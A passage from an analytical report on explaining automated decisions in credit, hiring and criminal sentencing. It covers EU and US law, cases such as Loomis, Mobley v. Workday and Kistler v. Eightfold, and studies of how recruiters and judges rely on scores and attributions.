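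Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably entitles people to such evidence. The case is strong for the recorded data, which Article 15 already covers, and for further facts, which people can present when they express their view. It is much weaker for conflicting predictions, because the CJEU asked for an explanation of the procedure the company applied, and a duty to train several more models would go well beyond that.

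### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that consumers should be given legal reasons for a decision instead of technical explanations. On this view, technical explanations were made for developers, and giving them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction" of transparency. In research that Górski cites, prospective users shown the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM were unsure what to make of it. Górski compares the reasons a bank should give to those of a judge, who gives legal reasons that others can examine and appeal without reporting every thought that led to the verdict. The bank should set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

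This would be easier to contest than a bar chart. If the bank says that its policy limits debt to 40% of income, the applicant can dispute the figure, the policy or its application. But a bank could write a respectable justification for a decision that its model made on other grounds. If the model refused an applicant because of a postcode, a letter about high debts would lead the applicant to dispute the wrong reason. The words "actually applied" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* seem to rule out such a letter. A justification is therefore useful alongside a faithful explanation, but relying on it alone is risky. Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules. Justifications written this way would need testing for the omissions described earlier.

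*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is more optimistic about the technical methods. It derives requirements from the AI Act with the help of a legal expert, assesses how well each method's properties match them, and ranks the methods by their potential for compliance. A bank could use such a ranking to choose a method, but it would still have to check whether the method's explanations of the bank's model are correct.

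### What a partial explanation can reveal

The disagreement is partly about how much an explanation has to prove. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues require enough to overturn the decision. But a person with rights under Article 22(3) can demand human intervention without proving anything first, and even weak evidence can help the reviewer decide where to look.

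Wrong data are the clearest example. Suppose the bank recorded a debt ratio of 45% because it counted a loan that the applicant had already repaid, and the true ratio is 33%. If the letter says that 35% would have been enough, the applicant can spot the mistake by calculating that their ratio was already lower. With the right figure, the score is 564 and the bank should approve. Leonelli objects that disputing a LIME or SHAP explanation means disputing an approximation of the model. That criticism does not apply to this letter, because running the model once can confirm that 35% would have passed.

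Still, the applicant was lucky, because an equally true letter about credit history would have revealed nothing about the repaid loan. The bank would catch such errors far more reliably if it sent every applicant the figures it used and asked whether they were correct.

Other errors take more knowledge to recognise. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes a hypothetical model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man, but would not have done so if he were not vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, so the pattern is sensible. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. The counterfactual would help him show that the prediction does not fit his case, but only if he knows how iron, diet and his illness are connected.

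Counterfactuals that reveal discrimination change characteristics the applicant can't change. If a bank would have approved a woman had she been a man, she can't use that to improve her application, but it is powerful evidence against the bank. A program that leaves out unchangeable inputs to give practical advice would hide this evidence. The bank would also have to check combinations of characteristics, because a model might refuse a foreign woman, a foreign man and a local woman with the same finances, and approve only a local man. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

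The paper therefore proposes letting affected people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is necessary because enough answers could reveal other people's data or let somebody copy the model. Case workers cost money, and a person with ten questions may still not ask the right one. But this arrangement would weaken Bordt and colleagues' main objection, since the bank would no longer choose which counterfactual the applicant sees. It is also compatible with the CJEU's suggestion, which referred to a variation in the person's data without saying who should choose it.

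## Hiring tools and court risk scores: when the reviewer is not the person affected

The clinical standard lets a doctor check an output on the patient's behalf. This is workable because the doctor has relevant expertise, can examine the patient without the software, has time to do so, and owes the patient a duty. Even under these conditions, explanations seldom helped clinicians reject wrong advice. Recruiters and judges also review outputs about other people, but they meet fewer of these conditions.

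| Condition | Clinician with exempt software | Recruiter with a ranked list | Judge with a risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Trained to diagnose and treat | May know the job, but seldom how to predict who will do it well | Trained in law, not in predicting re-arrest |
| Independent access to the case | Can examine the patient and read the record | Has every application, but uses the list to avoid reading them all | Has the file and hears both sides |
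| Time | Enough for a review, or the software counts as a device | Often a few minutes or less per application | Often weeks before a sentence, sometimes minutes at a bail hearing |
| Duty to the affected person | Must act for the patient | Works for the employer, and must not discriminate | Owes the defendant a fair hearing, but must also protect the public |

A sentencing judge is much closer to the doctor's position than a recruiter is. Unlike most patients and job applicants, the defendant also has a lawyer whose job is to find faults in the evidence.

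Recruiters and judges also get less feedback than doctors. A doctor who wrongly dismisses a warning may see the patient deteriorate. A recruiter almost never learns that a rejected applicant would have been excellent, and a judge can't learn that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble, so both are unlikely to discover when a score or its explanation tends to be wrong.

### What each party sees in hiring

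Colorado's draft rules for a new law on automated decisions, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), include an employer that uses a tool to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. In a case like this, the parties typically know very different things:

| Party | Sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
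| Candidate | Their own application, a rejection, and perhaps a notice that the employer uses a tool | Their score and rank, the reasons, or anything about other applicants |
| Recruiter | Applications, scores and ranks, and sometimes labels or a chart | How the tool weighs its inputs, or how the 77 rejected people would have performed |
| Employer | Its own settings, its rejection rates and the performance of the people it hires | The vendor's code and training data |
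| Vendor | The model, its training data and scores from many employers | Interviews and later job performance, unless employers share them |

If the recruiter reads only the top ten applications, no one reviews the other 77 outputs. A chart attached to the application in 61st place might show an obvious mistake, but that helps the applicant only if someone opens the chart. A doctor, by contrast, usually sees the patient whatever the software recommends.

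The lawsuit *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns job candidates' objections to hiring software that Eightfold sells to large companies. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered data on applicants from sources such as social media and gave each a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a survey by the employment law firm Epstein Becker Green. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that they also allege the software labeled applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before any person read their applications. The National Law Review quotes the plaintiff Erin Kistler: "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues." Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates intentionally shared or that its customers provided.

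In *Mobley v. Workday*, another suit over screening software, Derek Mobley had little more evidence of how he was screened. He received one rejection email at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggested that no person had read his application, and it was better evidence about the process than anything in the email.

### Rules that require notice, audits or reasons

American rules on hiring tools mostly require employers to tell candidates that they use a tool or to test it for bias. Few require employers to give reasons for a particular rejection.

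| Rule | What it requires | Reasons for an individual result? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Advance notice and a published annual bias audit | No | In force since July 2023 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Notice that the employer uses AI | No | In force since January 2026 |
| California anti-discrimination regulations | No discrimination through automated systems | No | In force since October 2025 |
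| California privacy regulations | Notice, a right to opt out with exceptions, and access to information | Partly, on request | From January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Disclosure after an adverse outcome, data correction and human review | Yes | From January 2027 |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) | A copy of any consumer report used, and a way to dispute it | No | In force, but its application to AI scores is disputed |

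New York City's law requires employers to give candidates ten business days' notice before using a tool on them. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that enforcement was weak at first. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's approach "ineffective" because of misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. The city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

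The city's audit compares groups using an impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 20 of 200 women and 30 of 200 men, the selection rates are 10% and 15%, and the ratio for women is 0.67. The auditor must calculate this ratio by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require a comparison by age or disability. An audit can reveal a pattern that doesn't appear in any individual explanation, but it can't show whether the tool treated a particular woman wrongly.

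Good explanations cannot replace such an audit either. When El Kacemi and colleagues retrained a model, its explanations became less faithful but its fairness did not change. They conclude that auditors have to measure fairness directly.

Two sets of California regulations apply to hiring tools. The anti-discrimination rules give employers a reason to test their tools for bias, because an agency investigating a complaint may consider whether they did so, but the rules don't require explanations. The privacy rules let applicants ask for information about a tool's logic and how the employer used the output. However, they apply only where the tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer whose recruiters make the decisions may not have to provide this information. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have created a broader duty for employers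 to explain certain automated decisions, according to Ballard Spahr's *California Governor Vetoes Employment Automated Decision Systems Bill*. The legislature passed a revised bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, in August 2026, but it covers firing and discipline, not hiring.

### Colorado's principal reasons

Colorado comes closest to applying the credit standard to hiring. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower law. When an automated tool materially influences a decision against somebody, the organisation must within 30 days send them a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's role. Under the draft rules, this account must also state the principal reasons accurately and specifically, so "credit score and length of employment" is acceptable but "internal standards" is not. If a reason was a score or an inference, such as a guess at somebody's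 socioeconomic status from their job history and location, the employer must disclose it and the data behind it.

The draft also states that an employer breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* infers that employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor cannot produce the reasons behind individual outputs. Vendors of black-box models would probably turn to attributions, which would bring the same problems as in lenders' notices, including the choice of baseline and reasons that change between runs. The draft says only that developers "should", where appropriate, give instructions for finding the main factors behind an output, and does not say how anyone should check accuracy.

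An employer cannot easily avoid these duties by adding a recruiter to the process. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the proposals presume that a score or rank influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome matches it. The employer can rebut this presumption, but may need records showing that someone exercised independent judgement.

The rules do not address the fact that a candidate's rank depends on who else applied. A lender's cutoff is usually fixed in advance, but the tenth-best score among 87 applicants changes with the applicant pool, so the same application could succeed one week and fail the next. An attribution compares the candidate with a baseline, so it can list their weaknesses accurately and still omit the deciding fact that stronger people applied. The draft allows but does not require employers to tell candidates how other people scored.

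The draft also exempts an employer that sends an FCRA notice from sending Colorado's account of the decision, as long as the notice includes information about the tool and the candidate's rights. The same exemption covers lenders, whose notices already contain principal reasons. But an FCRA notice about a job does not have to give any reason. It names the company that supplied the report and says that this company did not make the decision and cannot explain it. A candidate screened with a consumer report could therefore learn less about the reasons for the decision than a candidate screened without one.

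Candidates will depend on the state to enforce the final rules because, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, the bill creates no new right for individuals to sue and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The right to human review applies only where it is commercially reasonable, and employers may withhold trade secrets if they tell the candidate they are doing so. The comment period on the draft ended on 26 October 2026. Epstein Becker Green says xAI, which sued to block the earlier act, may renew its challenge after the state adopts final rules.

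### The cases against Eightfold and Workday

The Eightfold plaintiffs argue that the software's scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, and that Eightfold must therefore follow the FCRA. They do not claim that the software is biased. If they are right, an employer would have to show an applicant the report before rejecting them because of it, and the applicant could dispute errors. The CFPB had supported this interpretation in Circular 2024-06, on "algorithmic scores" for employment decisions, but withdrew it in May 2025 together with its two circulars on credit notices, according to Morgan Lewis. The statute did not change, so the court must now decide whether the scores are consumer reports.

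Eightfold replies that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses applicants' own information for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In a later brief, it denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The dispute is partly about which data the software uses. The comparison with a credit bureau is weak if the software reads only the CV that a candidate uploaded, and much stronger if it adds data from elsewhere. A federal judge heard argument on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green surveyed the case about a month later.

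A win for the plaintiffs would help applicants whose files contain mistakes. Someone whose profile lists the wrong degree could have it corrected without an attribution. A win would do little for applicants whose data are right but whom the model assesses badly. Under Colorado's draft, it might even leave applicants with a copy of their file instead of a statement of reasons.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor is liable for discrimination when employers use its tools. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening disadvantages people by race, age and disability. In 2024 the court let them argue that Workday acts as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it allowed other applicants to join the age claim. In March 2026 it rejected Workday's argument that applicants cannot bring age claims over a policy's unequal effects. On 22 June it largely refused to dismiss the latest complaint. Maatman,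 Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the court held California's discrimination law may apply because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate.

The evidence in *Mobley* will have to come from results across many applicants, as in the iTutorGroup settlement. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that some bias tests Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction may be privileged, but that the plaintiffs can obtain the underlying data on how the tools performed. That data is more useful to them than a stated reason for each rejection would be. However, the legal basis for using such evidence is being challenged. According to Mills, the US Department of Justice argued in June 2026 that federal guidelines on unequal effects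 conflict with the main employment discrimination statute, and 14 state attorneys general replied in September that claims based on unequal effects remain valid.

### Loomis and Houston

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered what a defendant may know about a risk score. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, after police linked him to a drive-by shooting he denied taking part in. The pre-sentence report included a bar chart of three COMPAS scores, all of which indicated a high risk on a scale from 1 to 10. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret.

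He could see the scores and check the questions and answers used to produce them, but he could not see how COMPAS weighed the answers or turned them into a score. Many of the answers came from public records or from him. The court held that this access was enough. COMPAS was only part of the information before the judge, who said the sentence would have been the same without it. But the court also ruled that such scores may not determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

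The court required pre-sentence reports to include warnings to judges that the company does not disclose the weights, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that researchers in some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The reports also had to include warnings that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers designed it for decisions by prison authorities, not for sentencing.

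With only these warnings, judges know to be careful but not what to do. A judge who reads that a score of 8 may be unreliable does not know whether it is too high or too low for this defendant, or by how much. An attribution could help more. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, reconstructed the COMPAS score for violent re-offending and attributed roughly 60% of it to age. Judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who doesn't know what drives the score might be lenient because a defendant is 19 and then harsh because the score is high, without noticing that age accounts for both. A faithful bar chart would show how much age contributed to the score, but it would not let the defendant test whether that weight is justified.

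A federal court in Texas was more demanding a year later. Houston's school district had rated teachers with a secret algorithm that estimated their effect on pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers for low ratings. The teachers' union sued. Its expert had limited access to the vendor's code but could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the court let the case go to trial on the claim that the district denied teachers due process by giving them no meaningful way to check their scores. The court reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions, so it did not order the vendor to reveal its secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not verify.

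A Texas trial court's pretrial ruling has much less authority than a state supreme court's judgment, and the facts also differed. Houston's district could end a career based on the ratings, whereas Loomis's judge had other evidence. Courts may reasonably require less access when the score matters less. But then the presence of a human decision-maker reduces what the affected person may see, even if the decision-maker relies on the score more than they admit. The Wisconsin judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score cannot be tested, and a judge may be sincere and still mistaken.

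### Machine-generated evidence and prisoners

American judges have considered a rule, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. According to Law360, which quotes the draft, the court could admit such evidence only if it meets the requirements for expert testimony in Rule 702(a)–(d). The party would have to show that the evidence rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that those methods were reliably applied to the case.

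The committee that oversees federal court rules decided in June 2026 not to proceed with the proposal and sent it back for further study, Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Critics say the draft is so broad that it could cover routine records such as GPS data. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association thinks the existing rules are sufficient, while the New York City Bar Association argues that they don't check for hidden errors and bias. The evidence committee scheduled a meeting with technical experts for 15 October.

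Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis anyway. The federal rules of evidence do not bind state courts, and even in federal courts they mostly do not apply to sentencing or bail, where judges use risk scores. The rule also concerns reliability rather than explanation, so a party would need validation results to satisfy it, and an attribution would contribute very little.

Prisoners are in an even weaker position than defendants because officials can profile them without a hearing. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights says it heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people. The committee warns that people often do not know that AI affects them and that opaque systems make it unclear why they received a given result, which threatens the right to an effective remedy. It wants the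 government to pass a dedicated AI bill and create a regulator. Better explanations alone would not solve this problem, because prisoners who do not know they have been scored cannot ask for an explanation.

### How recruiters and judges respond to scores

Recruiters can lose accuracy both by ignoring scores and by relying on them. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Recruits stayed about 15% longer after the test came in. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with people who left sooner, which suggests that on average their overrides reflected bias or error rather than useful knowledge. (Staying in a job is a narrow measure of a good hire.)

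Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) found over-reliance in an experiment where 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI. Those given a better AI were less accurate than those given a worse one, apparently because they put in less effort. People also adopt a tool's bias. In *No Thoughts, Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between candidates using recommendations from a simulated AI that preferred certain racial groups. When the bias was severe, participants followed it in about 90% of cases. These participants were online volunteers rather than recruiters, and nobody's job depended on the result. Recruiters at work might be more careful, or they might be less careful because they have more applications to process.

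These experiments tested scores and recommendations, but Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested attributions in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants read short biographies and judged each person's occupation. They also saw an AI's prediction, with the words that had influenced it highlighted. When the highlighted words were gendered, participants thought the AI less fair and overrode it more often, whether its prediction was right or wrong. The explanations changed participants' behaviour but did not help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, much as happened with many clinicians.

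Judges seem less inclined than recruiters to follow a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge received a risk score before deciding on bail. The score had little effect on the decisions. A follow-up analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that it did not significantly improve their accuracy either. This matters for the debate over interpretable models because the score was itself interpretable. It uses nine factors with published weights, so the judge could have worked out where every point came from.

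*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores in Virginia led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but found no robust evidence that re-offending fell. Judges kept giving young defendants lenient sentences despite their high scores. That looks like an error if the only aim is to prevent crime, but much better if a judge is supposed to consider blame as well as risk. Testing whether reviewers "correctly" reject an output therefore makes less sense in a courtroom than in a clinic, where the patient either has pneumonia or does not.

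### A true reason that the candidate cannot use

Suppose an employer receives 87 applications for an accounting job and scores them with the formula

$$\text{score}=40+4\times\text{years of experience}+15\times\text{certificate}-1.5\times\text{months out of work}$$

where "certificate" is 1 for people who have one and 0 for everyone else, and the last term covers the past five years. One candidate has six years of experience, a certificate and a gap of 14 months, during which she had cancer treatment. Her score is 40 + 24 + 15 − 21 = 58. The ten people invited to interview all scored at least 70.

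The average applicant has five years of experience and two months out of work, and 60% have the certificate, so the average score is 66. Compared with that baseline, her attributions are:

| Input | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Experience | +4 |
| Certificate | +6 |
| Months out of work | −18 |
| Total | −8 |

The formula is readable and the attributions are exact. A recruiter who opens the applicant's file sees that the gap explains the low score. The applicant's covering letter mentions the treatment and says that she has recovered. With the average gap of two months she would have scored 76, so the recruiter decides to interview her. The attribution meets the reviewer's need by identifying the one input worth questioning, and the recruiter has other information with which to question it.

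Now suppose nobody opens the file, and the employer writes to her that the principal reason for her rejection was a gap in her employment. The reason is true and specific enough for Colorado's draft rules. But she has nothing to correct, because she was out of work for 14 months. If she asks for a review, the employer can answer that it applied its formula correctly.

She may well suspect disability discrimination, since the letter gives her a reason to. In *Mobley*, the court allowed a similar claim to proceed, based on allegations that the tools treat gaps linked to medical leave as a proxy for disability. To support her suspicion, she would need to know how the formula affects other people who took medical leave and whether gaps predict poor work at all. Suppose that over several years the employer interviewed 6 of 300 applicants with gaps of a year or more (2%) and 360 of 3,000 others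 (12%). Only the employer would have these figures, and New York City's audit would not reveal them because it does not cover disability.

### One explanation, two explanations or an independent expert

Giving the candidate the recruiter's chart would be the simplest remedy, but the chart would be less useful to her than it was to the recruiter. Sharing it would prevent the employer from giving her a different explanation from the one it gives its staff, and she would see that experience and the certificate had counted in her favour. But the chart was useful to the recruiter because the recruiter could compare it with the rest of the file and change the result, and the candidate can't do either. The chart also leaves out the score of 70 that she had to reach, and few applicants would know what −18 means relative to a baseline.

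Separate explanations would suit each reader better. The recruiter would get the chart beside the application, with a warning about inputs that often mislead. The candidate would get the figures the employer used, her score, the lowest score that won an interview, and a statement that no person had read her application. She could then spot a wrong figure, ask for a human review and explain the gap to someone who could act on it. Colorado's draft already takes a similar approach by asking developers to instruct employers and employers to inform candidates.

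An employer that knows the employment gap is legally risky could stress some other true weakness in its letters, so that the two explanations no longer match. This would be harder if both explanations had to come from the same stored calculation, with a fixed baseline, and if a regulator could inspect the record. Vendors will also object that candidates who know the formula can game it, for instance by hiding gaps. That concern is fair for claims nobody verifies, but much weaker for a certificate or a past job that the employer can check.

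Neither arrangement tells the candidate how the formula treats other people. An independent expert with access to the model and past applications could find out by rerunning her application with a shorter gap, comparing interview rates for people who had and had not taken medical leave, and checking whether gaps predict performance. Courts, including European ones, can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the material. But partial access may not be enough. Houston's teachers had an expert who saw some of the code and still could not reproduce the scores.

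Expert access helps the affected person most in contesting a decision, and it barely needs post-hoc explanations, as Bordt and colleagues argue about examiners. But hardly anyone will pay an expert over one lost interview, and someone facing a bail hearing tomorrow has no time for one. Expert access suits regulators, unions, public defenders and groups of applicants, who can spread the cost over many similar cases. They still need people to come forward, and a candidate who has received only a rejection has little reason to. So expert access works best alongside the separate letter, which gives the candidate her data, her score and a reason to suspect the gap. The expert can then establish whether her suspicion is justified.
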